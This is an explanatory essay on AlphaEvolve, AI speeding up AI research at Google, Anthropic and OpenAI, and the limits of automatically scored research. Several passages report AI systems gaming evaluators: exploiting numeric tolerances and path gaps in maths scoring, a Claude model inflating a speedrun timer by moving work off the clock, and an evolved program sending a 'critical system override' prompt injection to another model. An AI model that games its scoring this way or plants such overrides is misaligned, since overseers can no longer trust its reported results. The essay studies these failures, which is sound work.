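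AlphaEvolve also sped up attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words in a passage to one another. It edited code that a compiler (a program that translates software into instructions for a chip) had already generated and optimised, in a format that developers don't normally edit. Automatic tests compared each edited version with the original on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. The attention code became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster. However, the model was already trained and in use, so the change made it faster to run but didn't speed up its training.

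The team gave AlphaEvolve the description of an arithmetic circuit inside the TPU's matrix multiplication unit. AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits, and Google's designers checked the change and included it in an upcoming TPU. The software that later turns such descriptions into physical circuits independently found the same improvement, so the chip would probably have had it anyway.

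### How much a faster kernel can save

The two figures for the tiling rule show roughly how much of Gemini's training time the kernel takes up. If the kernel accounts for a share $f$ of that time and becomes 1.23 times as fast, the total falls by $f(1 - 1/1.23)$. Setting this equal to 1% gives

$$f = \frac{0.01}{1 - 1/1.23} \approx 0.053$$

or about 5%. If "23% faster" means instead that the kernel's running time fell by 23%, the share is about 4%. The estimate is rough because 23% is an average over many matrix shapes, and training may use some of them much more than others.

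Even a kernel that took no time would therefore cut Gemini's training time by only about 5%, and AlphaEvolve has already achieved about a fifth of that reduction. Speeding up one part of a process can never save more time than that part takes, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

Another way to judge the 1% is to compare it with ordinary progress. AI developers keep finding better training methods, so they need less computing each year to reach a given level of performance. If these methods improve efficiency threefold every year, a 1% gain equals $365 \times \ln 1.01 / \ln 3$, or about three days of progress. The exact rate makes little difference, since the gain would equal about five days at a twofold yearly improvement and less than two days at a tenfold one.

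### When savings become a loop

People use the term "self-improvement" for very different things. The tiling rule by itself is a one-off saving that makes Gemini's training 1% cheaper from then on. Google can also make a series of savings, because each new chip needs new tiling rules and there are many other programs to speed up. Together, these savings can be worth a great deal even if the pace of improvement never increases. Recursive self-improvement requires each gain to make the next one larger or quicker.

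The kernel result could in principle feed such a loop. Google could spend the computing it saves on training a better model, and AlphaEvolve gets better results when it runs on a better model. To see how strong the loop is, suppose that each gain leads to a further gain $r$ times as large. An initial gain $g$ then grows to

$$g + rg + r^2g + \dots = \frac{g}{1-r}$$

as long as $r$ is less than 1. If the work of finding savings grows in proportion to the computing available, the 1% saving leads to a further saving about 1% as large, so $r$ is 0.01. The total comes to 1.0101%, and the feedback has added only about a ten-thousandth of Gemini's training time. The process would run away only if $r$ reached 1, meaning that every gain led to another at least as large.

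The result is still modest if Google starts a new search every round. Suppose the first search finds a saving of 1%, and each later search finds a new saving 1% larger than the one before. The saving per search would take 70 rounds to double to 2%, which is more than 17 years at one round every three months.

In 2025, Novikov and colleagues called the gains from this loop "moderate" and put the time for feedback to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve "on the order of months". As a natural next step, they proposed a more direct route, which is to train the next generation of language models on what AlphaEvolve achieves. A new model would then start with abilities that its predecessor could match only through a long search. AlphaEvolve already included one small form of self-improvement. Its language model suggests changes to the instructions in its own prompts, and the system evolves these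 alongside the programs. This improves how the system uses the model without changing the model itself. Results on matrix multiplication got worse without this feature.

Romero (2025) made a stronger claim in *How Google Created an AI That Improves Itself*, calling AlphaEvolve "recursively self-improving" and, in a way, the beginning of Gemini improving itself. He thought the numbers were only "ok" and based his argument on the feedback loop, in which Gemini proposes programs that improve the chips and the training of later versions of Gemini. That loop does exist, but its consequences are completely different if $r$ is 0.01 than if it is 1. Romero also described the process as automated from start to finish, with no human involved. That is true of a single search, but people chose the kernel as a target, built the evaluator and decided to deploy the result.

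### Time saved for engineers

The calculation so far includes only computing time, but the engineering time saved may matter more. Finding a tiling rule used to take several months of engineering and now takes days. A laboratory that brings new chips into use quickly can train its next model sooner, and its kernel engineers can work on harder problems.

AlphaEvolve's use inside Google has also grown. In their May 2026 report on its first year, Novikov and colleagues describe it as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. It also found better cache replacement policies, which are rules for what to remove from a computer's fast memory when it fills up. The search took two days, while comparable work had taken people months. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, says AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit design so "counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its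 next TPUs. In Spanner, Google's database, a rule that AlphaEvolve refined reduced excess data written to storage by 20%.

AlphaEvolve seems to keep producing savings, and at a faster rate than in 2025. This is weaker evidence of a feedback loop, because Novikov and colleagues don't update the 1% figure for Gemini's training or estimate how much sooner any model or chip arrived. The largest improvements in training speed they report are at other companies. Klarna, a payments firm, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which works on computational chemistry, sped up the training of its models of the forces between atoms about fourfold. These companies' code may have had more room for improvement because specialists had worked on it less, whereas Google's kernel already had a rule designed by experts.

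A formula for research output gives some idea of how engineers' time compares with computing. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses one proposed by Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk:

$$\text{speed of AI R\&D} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

Here $L$ is the effective amount of research labour and $C$ is the amount of computing power. If the 1% saving applied to all of a company's computing, research would go about 0.45% faster. The company could get the same benefit by making its researchers 0.8% more productive, which is about 20 minutes in a 40-hour week. A tool that saved every researcher an hour a week would therefore speed up research much more than the tiling rule. The exponents are rough guesses, but the tool would still come out ahead if they were quite different.

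But savings in labour are limited in the same way as savings in computing. Tuning kernels is one part of developing AI, and reducing it from months to days does little to speed up the rest. To speed up AI development much by saving labour, AlphaEvolve would have to help with a large share of what researchers do, including tasks for which nobody has written a scoring function. General coding agents already help with many such tasks.

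### Coding agents at Anthropic and OpenAI

According to *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview about quadrupled their output.

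These figures measure activity and opinion, and Anthropic says the eightfold increase "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. It expects the true effect in March was somewhat below fourfold. Developers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. As Kwa recounts, METR found in early 2025 that experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

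Kwa estimated how much the additional code increases research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a simple economic model multiplies each researcher's output by $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8. The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and to around 2 if AI also writes nearly twice as many lines to do the same job. Kwa's central guess is 2.5, though colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. In Greenblatt's formula, making researchers 2.5 times as productive makes AI research only about 1.7 times as fast, because the supply of computing doesn't grow with their productivity. This speedup is still more than a hundred times the effect of AlphaEvolve's tiling rule, even if the rule's saving applied to all computing.

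One of Anthropic's tests closely resembles AlphaEvolve's kernel task. For each new model, the company supplies code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks for correctness. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a speed-up of real training. The test is good evidence of how quickly models have improved at well-defined optimisation tasks but weak evidence of how much faster a company can train its next model, as the contrast with the 1% reduction in Gemini's training time suggests.

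Anthropic also had Claude-based agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments themselves, which goes well beyond editing a program in a fixed loop. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring scheme, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

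To test judgement more directly, Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. It gave models the record up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This sample favoured the models, because Anthropic had picked cases where the researcher's choice could have been better. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time. Anthropic concludes that people still have an advantage in choosing goals. It also reports that reviewing all the new code has become a bottleneck, another example of Amdahl's law.

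*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, an article in The Decoder, describes a more literal case of AI building AI, as reported by OpenAI. In post-training, developers give a model particular skills and behaviours after its initial training. A researcher gave Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, short and incomplete instructions. Sol found suitable settings, chose the chips, started the training and checked that it ran properly. Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said at the launch that "the automated researcher is pretty close".

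Her colleague Jason Liu later explained that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own post-training, and that Sol had adapted them for the smaller model. He estimated that the work would otherwise have taken two senior researchers perhaps an extra two weeks, and still called it "a huge deal". That is a saving of about four person-weeks of skilled labour. It doesn't show a model designing a better successor, because Luna was a smaller model and Sol was following an existing recipe. OpenAI also reported that Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on an internal index of AI research tasks, such as debugging, kernel optimisation and improving another model. But the index measures ability, and neither it nor the rise in experiments per researcher shows how much faster OpenAI's research is going.

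### METR's measurement of acceleration

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to answering that question, because METR measured the models' own progress. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

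The main evidence is an index that combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) into a single score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were closer to 1.3 or 3.

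A faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI is responsible. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on a similar index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. That change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents could do very little research at the time, so a new training method can evidently nearly double the pace of progress without help from automated researchers. METR's comparison period starts at about the same time, so the acceleration it measured comes on top of the earlier one.

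*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes 80% of the new acceleration to AI, with other factors probably more important in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. This matches Kwa's estimate, but the agreement is partly luck, because the two calculations have different starting points and both include guesses. If the pace is really only 1.4 times the old one, AI makes progress about 1.3 times as fast, which is still a far larger effect than anyone has shown for AlphaEvolve.

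Outsiders can't fully check METR's judgement. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published assessment, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic also chose to invite METR, and Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that it did so while preparing to sell shares to the public, when a reputation for rapid progress could be valuable. But METR accepts no payment for such work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes it less likely that they read their own expectations into ambiguous data.

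It is less certain what the acceleration covers. Most benchmarks consist of well-posed problems, so METR's main measurement, like AlphaEvolve's results, can show rapid progress on tasks with clear answers but is much weaker evidence about open-ended research. Unlike the kernel result, however, it captures the combined effect of everything that went into a new model, including any bottlenecks that kept faster coding from producing faster progress. If a company wrote eight times as much code but the extra code was useless, its models would not improve twice as fast.

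Anthropic's own estimates rose during 2026. In April it described the acceleration as "well short of" a doubling due to AI, and by late September it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In an early November filing for its share sale, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns an earlier date, concludes more cautiously that the company's July models had plausibly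 crossed its early warning threshold.

AI could double the pace of progress without creating a loop. If it makes researchers more productive by a fixed amount, progress will be faster but will not keep accelerating. In a strong loop, better models would also increase the speed-up, from 2 times to 3 and then to 5. Anthropic's rising estimates are consistent with a strong loop, but they came from different methods and cover only a few months. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year.

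## How much of research can be scored automatically?

AlphaEvolve can work only on problems for which someone can supply an automated evaluator, which Novikov and colleagues call its main limitation. Because it can't handle tasks that need experiments by hand, they kept to mathematics, computer science and the tuning of computer systems, where a program can usually do the scoring. In the natural sciences, people can simulate or automate only some experiments. Google Cloud also asks customers who buy access to AlphaEvolve to establish a scoring function before the search begins.

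Tests take far more time and money in some fields than in others, as Zitnik explains in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026). In mathematics and program search, checking a candidate takes almost no time or money and often happens as soon as the system generates it. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and its result settles only part of the question, so producing hypotheses faster may just lengthen the queue for the laboratory. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) discusses a survey of 637 British and American researchers by Google and MIT FutureTech. The researchers reported that AI saved them about seven hours a week, but nearly half also had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. One would expect a backlog if testing were the bottleneck, but the survey doesn't show that AI caused it.

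### Which steps the search performs

Besides searching for an answer, someone has to choose the question, make it precise, build a test, interpret what the search finds and decide what to do next. In AlphaEvolve's mathematical work, people and AI divided these steps roughly as follows:

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question | mathematicians |
| Making it precise | mathematicians, later with an AI assistant |
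| Building the evaluator | mathematicians and engineers, later with an AI assistant that drafts the code |
| Searching for solutions | AlphaEvolve |
| Interpreting the result | mostly mathematicians, sometimes with other AI systems |
| Deciding what to do next | mathematicians |

Some of the most important human work came after AlphaEvolve's search had finished. Novikov and colleagues' summary diagram, in which a human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?", makes the human part look like a single decision at the start.

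Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how five mathematicians studied how large the d-invariant can get. The d-invariant measures, loosely, the complexity of the network of orderings that lie between two given orderings of a set of items. Jordan Ellenberg, who had also spotted the symmetry in FunSearch's cap set program, asked a colleague at Google DeepMind to run AlphaEvolve on the problem overnight. It produced about 50 lines of code. Ellenberg realised that when the number of items was a power of 2, the program could be shortened to about five lines, which the group could analyse by hand. They found that the network in these cases was a gigantic hypercube, a cube in many dimensions. One of them said that mathematicians had overlooked this structure for 50 years.

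"We didn't ask AlphaEvolve to find big hypercubes," Ellenberg said. The evaluator measured only the d-invariant, so it would have given the same score to an equally large but shapeless network. People recognised that the object AlphaEvolve found was interesting for a reason the score didn't measure.

Other AI systems can do part of the interpreting. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets, sets of points that contain a line in every direction. It found a new construction in three dimensions. Deep Think, a version of Gemini built for long reasoning, proved that the construction worked, and AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, turned the proof into one a computer could check. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check it themselves.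 AI has become much better at proofs since then, so this is probably the part of the human work that has shrunk the most.

### The human share in 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some already solved, and reported on all of them, including those they attempted only briefly. By Quanta Magazine's count, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in eight. Reporting every problem largely answers Davis's complaint that the white paper described only the problems on which AlphaEvolve had made progress.

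The improvement rate of 34% is higher than the white paper's 20%, but neither figure shows how much of mathematics an evaluator can score. The team picked problems from the literature and could restate most of them as finding the best possible value of some number. Even then, AlphaEvolve could often work on only one side of the problem, since a better example sets a new record but can't show that no better one exists.

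The team beat the published record on one of the easier problems with a few dollars' worth of calls to a small language model. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have reached any one of the results in a few months, while he and his colleagues, who weren't experts in many of these areas, needed a day or two.

However, Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem, and that insightful advice in the prompt almost always improved the result. In one experiment, a small hint was enough. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid, here with $q^2$ points, such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to make the set as small as possible. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only about $q \log q$ of the grid's points. The team then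 told it that leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ was possible, without saying how, and it eventually found several ways to do so. For $q = 10{,}201$, ignoring constant factors, that means leaving out a million points instead of 94,000.

The team could give that hint because mathematicians already knew the answer. On an open problem, a user could only guess at a target. The experiment therefore suggests that AlphaEvolve's success at matching known results may overstate how well it would do on open problems.

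Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but required combining standard ideas in the right way. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. They suggest that mathematicians might one day label some problems "AlphaEvolve-hard", so that they would at least know where not to expect an easy improvement.

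### Getting the score right

An evaluator also has to reward the right thing, because a search that tries thousands of programs is very effective at finding flaws in the evaluator. Tao's blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025) gives an example from the 67 problems. The team wanted a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. Their first evaluator treated distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve placed many of the corners at almost the same spot, so the evaluator accepted unequal distances as equal.

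There was a similar loophole in the moving sofa problem, where the goal is to find the largest shape that can turn a corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve described the sofa's path as a list of positions, and a sofa can fit at every listed position but pass through a wall between them. The team therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. With this stricter evaluator, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best possible sofa and found new designs for variants of the problem, including a three-dimensional one. Tao writes that making an evaluator safe from such exploits took a "non-trivial amount of human effort".

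A score can also be correct but fail to guide the search. When the team looked for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another, they could have scored each arrangement by its number of touching pairs. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better and faster because it rose as the cylinders got closer.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* studies this kind of work. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent nine months developing an interface for AlphaEvolve with in-house experts, then gave it to 11 mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe for three months. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments, or about 200 each, on problems they chose. The researchers interviewed them, read their messages to the development team and logged every experiment.

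The in-house experts did the many months of refining goals and scores that the study describes. They would start from a sound mathematical goal, and AlphaEvolve would satisfy it literally without doing what they intended, or search badly for it. The outside mathematicians had an easier start because the developers had built these lessons into an AI assistant that drafts the evaluator from a description of the problem. The mathematicians could also test the setup cheaply, and another AI agent checked it for known loopholes. One participant said getting started was so easy that any passing idea seemed worth trying.

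Participants still had to revise their scores repeatedly. One wanted to cut all the edges of a figure with as few flat slices as possible, but the number of slices alone didn't show whether the search was getting closer. The participant thought the natural partial score would reward cutting most of the edges, but warned that cutting 99% of them is a very different problem from cutting them all. A member of the development team suggested a high penalty for missed edges, so that the search could pass through incomplete arrangements while still favouring complete ones. In another experiment, AlphaEvolve wrote its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. A participant recalled that often, when the search seemed to be going well, "it was cheating".

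The study doesn't measure how many hours people spent on each step, so the human share of the work can't be calculated from it. Its participants also had no limits on their computing budget, and AlphaEvolve's own developers ran it. But it gives good reason to doubt that people can write down a goal and leave, even in mathematics, where goals are easier to state exactly than in almost any other field.

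Google's instructions to its customers point the same way. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that if the total score is a weighted sum of several scores, the search may raise one of them and ignore the rest. Finding good weights may take two or three trial runs. Another risk arises when the user writes a constraint as a penalty,

$$\text{total} = \text{score} - w \times \text{penalty}$$

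because breaking the constraint pays whenever it raises the score by more than $w$ times the penalty. The user has to guess in advance how much the search could gain by cheating, and set $w$ higher than that.

### Is AI research easier to score?

AI research may be an exception to much of this because it has many ready-made scores. Developers can measure a model's training loss (how badly it predicts the next piece of text), a program's running time, and results on hundreds of benchmarks. AlphaEvolve's evaluators can already train and test a machine-learning model. The white paper's example prompt includes a program that trains an image classifier and is scored on the classifier's accuracy.

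Much of the work at leading AI companies consists of trying variations on known techniques and keeping those that lower the loss or raise a benchmark score. A system that needs an automatic evaluator, as AlphaEvolve does, might automate a large part of that work while biology was still held up by slow experiments. If the resulting AI models were then better at everything else, the need for an evaluator would have delayed the automation of other sciences only a little. This argument is a serious reply to anyone who dismisses AlphaEvolve because of that need.

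How far the reply succeeds depends partly on how much computing and time each test takes. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours on evaluating a candidate. A search with 5,000 candidates would then take 500,000 compute-hours. A large company can supply that much, but if testing a candidate meant training a leading model, a single test would take far more. AlphaEvolve's program for matrix multiplication also needed 15 mutations, each building on the last. If scoring each one had required a two-week training run, the chain would have taken 30 weeks, no matter how many machines worked in parallel.

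Researchers avoid this by testing ideas on small models, but a small test predicts the large-scale result imperfectly. Suppose that the two have a correlation of $\rho$ and that both follow a bell curve. If the search keeps the best of $n$ candidates, the expected large-scale quality of the winner is

$$\rho \times m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the average top score among $n$ candidates, in standard deviations above the mean. For 1,000 candidates $m_n$ is about 3.2, so with a correlation of 0.5 the winner would really be about 1.6 standard deviations better than average. Half of the apparent gain disappears, but the rest is well worth having.

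An imperfect score can therefore be useful, unless the correlation breaks down among the top candidates. This happened with the polygons, where the highest scores came from programs that exploited the evaluator. Anthropic's agents had a milder version of this problem when their method for supervising stronger models didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

These objections hardly apply to kernels, whose running time can be measured in moments on the actual chip and is very close to what the company cares about. They apply much more to a new training method, whose value may become clear only at full scale, and to decisions about which abilities a model should have. AlphaEvolve's successes in AI development have come from the part of the work that is easiest to score, so they are weak evidence about the rest.

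Reed (2026) takes the objection further in *The Goodhart Singularity*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. His example is SWE-bench, which tests whether AI systems can fix problems in real software. The software's maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that the automatic grader accepts. Reed grants that AI may soon automate AI research, but he thinks that a company whose models improved themselves against benchmarks, cut off from the rest of the economy, would only appear to approach superintelligence.

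He argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that for most valuable tasks there is nothing to practise on. The internet contains a lot of finished code, but for negotiating or running a company it mostly contains descriptions and advice. He thinks simulations can't provide the missing practice, because the outcome often depends on what customers or voters want, which nobody knows until they act. A better learning algorithm wouldn't help either, since the automated researchers would need a varied set of real problems to tell whether it was better.

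Reed admits that some of this is a guess. His argument depends on skills learned in one field carrying over poorly to others, which may change as models improve. The isolated data centre is also an extreme case, because AI companies already sell their models widely and can learn from how customers use them. His argument is a better reason to expect delays between the automation of AI research and superhuman performance elsewhere than to think those delays must be long.

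Some people in online debates about AI timelines make a related argument about AI research itself. They expect current methods to be enough to automate research on methods of the same kind, since most of that research consists of recombining known techniques and checking a score. But they think general intelligence may need a different kind of system. If so, automation would quickly take the current approach as far as it can go, which would still fall short of general intelligence. They accept that the result might still be a tool powerful enough to help people find the missing approach.

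That depends on whether a score can guide a search towards a fundamentally new approach. Researchers can use existing tests to recognise one after someone has built it. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, set records on standard translation benchmarks when it was introduced in 2017. But a new approach may need years of development before it beats a mature one, and a search that keeps only the best performers would discard it early. AlphaEvolve's database preserves some weaker programs for this reason, but only within a single search.

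### Language models as judges

If people can't write an evaluator for a task, they might ask a language model to judge the results. AlphaEvolve already allows this for qualities that are hard to put into code, such as the simplicity of a program. Novikov and colleagues hadn't optimised the system for this kind of judging, but they proposed having language models comment on high-level ideas before AlphaEvolve turns the ideas into code and tests them.

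Most of the evidence on language models as judges of research ideas is discouraging. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), models were given related work and a set of criteria to grade an idea's novelty. They mostly gave middling to good grades and avoided the verdict "not novel" because they nearly always found some aspect to call new.

Language models also tend to favour ideas that language models wrote. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 gave AI-generated hypotheses an average novelty score of 7.30 and the scientists' own hypotheses 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. Human experts' ratings did not support this preference. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) reports a similar bias for research questions. Model judges preferred model-generated questions, which experts found narrow or too closely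 tied to the papers the model had read.

Choosing the judge carefully doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, an October 2026 study of six models, finds that small changes to the prompt can swing a judge's accuracy, especially on AI-generated ideas. In one comparison, the judge with steadier accuracy on human ideas collapsed on AI-generated ones. A judge that does well when tested on published papers could therefore prove unreliable when used to guide an automated search.

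A search would also test the judge harder than these studies did, since it would make thousands of attempts to find whatever the judge rewards. In one experiment by Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that could question a weaker language model in a logic puzzle about truth-tellers and liars. One program got a perfect score by sending the model a message, quoted by a reader of Tao's post, that announced a "critical system override" and ordered it to tell the truth. The weaker model was part of the puzzle and not a judge, but a judge that reads text from the programs it grades would be vulnerable to the same trick.

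Developers could instead train a model to judge research using ratings by human experts, and a good one could save the experts a lot of reading. But it would also learn their mistakes, and experts are not very good at judging ideas that nobody has tried.

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) compared reviewers' scores for research ideas before and after the ideas were carried out. Some ideas came from experts and others from a language model, and 43 researchers were randomly assigned ideas to carry out. Scores for the AI-generated ideas fell significantly more on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures afterward. The models of 2026 may well have better ideas, but a judge that perfectly imitated the reviewers' first impressions would have preferred the wrong ideas in this study. Language models seem more useful for deciding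 which ideas to test first, as Novikov and colleagues proposed, than for replacing the test.

### Building more evaluators

The alternative is to build real evaluators for more kinds of work. Novikov and colleagues expected AlphaEvolve's success to encourage this, and the range of uses has grown. Their May 2026 report mentions uses in electricity grids and physics as well as computing. Tao found that each evaluator made the next one easier to build, because the team could adapt much of the code and many of the prompts to similar problems.

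It is less clear how easy it can become to build evaluators for unfamiliar work. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI models, where each engineer spends about a week on an environment that corrects a single weakness. At that rate, covering a profession would take a great many engineers, unless AI systems could build the environments themselves. The assistant in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* is a step toward that, but its first drafts were often wrong and mathematicians had to correct them. The study also provides only limited evidence that the automatic check for loopholes improved the experiments.

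Mathematics has an advantage because a computer can check a formal proof with complete reliability. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* says that either a computer or an expert must confirm the proof of correctness for discoveries in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Most sciences have no equivalent of a proof checker. A good simulator of how drugs affect cells would let AlphaEvolve search for molecules quickly, but a laboratory would still have to test whether the top-scoring molecule works or scored well only because of an error in the simulator.

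## How do AI systems fare as research tasks become less well defined?

In studies from 2026, AI agents made real progress on research tasks with a fixed automatic score. They did much worse when they had to invent a new method, write a publishable paper or judge research proposals. The studies differ in their budgets, their judges and the human work they use for comparison, so the lack of a fixed score may explain only part of the difference in performance.

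### Contests to train a model faster

A speedrun in machine learning is a public contest to train a small model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The evaluator measures time, as it did for AlphaEvolve's kernel, but contestants can change almost any part of the training. In the NanoGPT speedrun, they train a language model with 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on eight Nvidia chips until its loss on new text falls to 3.28. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

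METR (2026) used this history to study which kinds of ideas make training faster. With help from an AI coding agent, it sorted the records by how non-obvious each idea was:

| Depth | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | using a library or adjusting a setting | upgrading to a newer version of PyTorch, a standard software library |
| Moderate | an adaptation that takes expertise | increasing the amount of text per training step in three phases |
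| Deep | a new idea, or a non-obvious one from another area | a new way to give the model information about pairs of neighbouring words |
| Breakthrough | new research that others adopt widely | Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters |

Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times as fast, and the deeper ideas account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. The 30% gain in one record came mostly from switching to a newly released library. In principle, an AI system without deep ideas could therefore have made most of the progress in this contest. But the deeper ideas were worth more to the field than a factor of 1.5, because developers later used one of them, Muon, in frontier-scale models such as Kimi K2.

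Four of the records credit both an AI agent and a person, and METR rated none of the four as deep. METR doesn't conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people, because recent human records look similar and four cases are too few to show a difference.

In a similar contest, entrants race to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, using a single chip. Jordan (2024) reported a time of 3.29 seconds in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* and later reduced it to 2.59 seconds. Hiverge, a company whose AI agent system also contributed to one of the NanoGPT records, then reached 1.98 seconds. AI may therefore have already helped set the record that three language models tried to beat in a 2026 experiment.

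Each model had five attempts, a budget of 100 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt, and no internet access. Claude Fable 5 reached 1.828 seconds, an improvement of 7.6%. It started training on pictures shrunk to 24 by 24 pixels, then used 28 by 28, and finally the full 32 by 32. This technique, called progressive resizing, was common in contests with larger pictures but new to CIFAR records. It would probably count on METR's scale as a moderate idea, adapted from elsewhere.

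Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on Hiverge's program. When they started from Jordan's slower one, they gained about 23%, mostly by shortening a training schedule that the experimenters had deliberately padded. The experimenters called these changes shallow. In one attempt, Opus 4.8 listed progressive resizing as an idea but wrongly treated it as already used in an existing program, and never tried it.

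Before the experimenters inspected Fable 5's result, the automatic timer showed a gain of 22%, but about two-thirds of that gain was false. Fable 5 had moved some of the work to before the clock started, added a 60-second pause to let the chip cool before the timed part, and resubmitted the same program to try to get a faster machine. This is called specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. In its notes, Fable 5 used the word "genuine" only for real speed-ups, so it apparently distinguished them from false ones. It often used these tricks after it had finished its legitimate work and an automatic message prompted it to keep going.

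AI models do not always game a long contest. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a report from Prime Intellect, which trains and tests AI models, covers 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the NanoGPT contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. After models exploited the statistical test in earlier experiments, the company fixed the random seeds and locked the program that checks records. Hundreds of automated audits of the new runs found no cheating.

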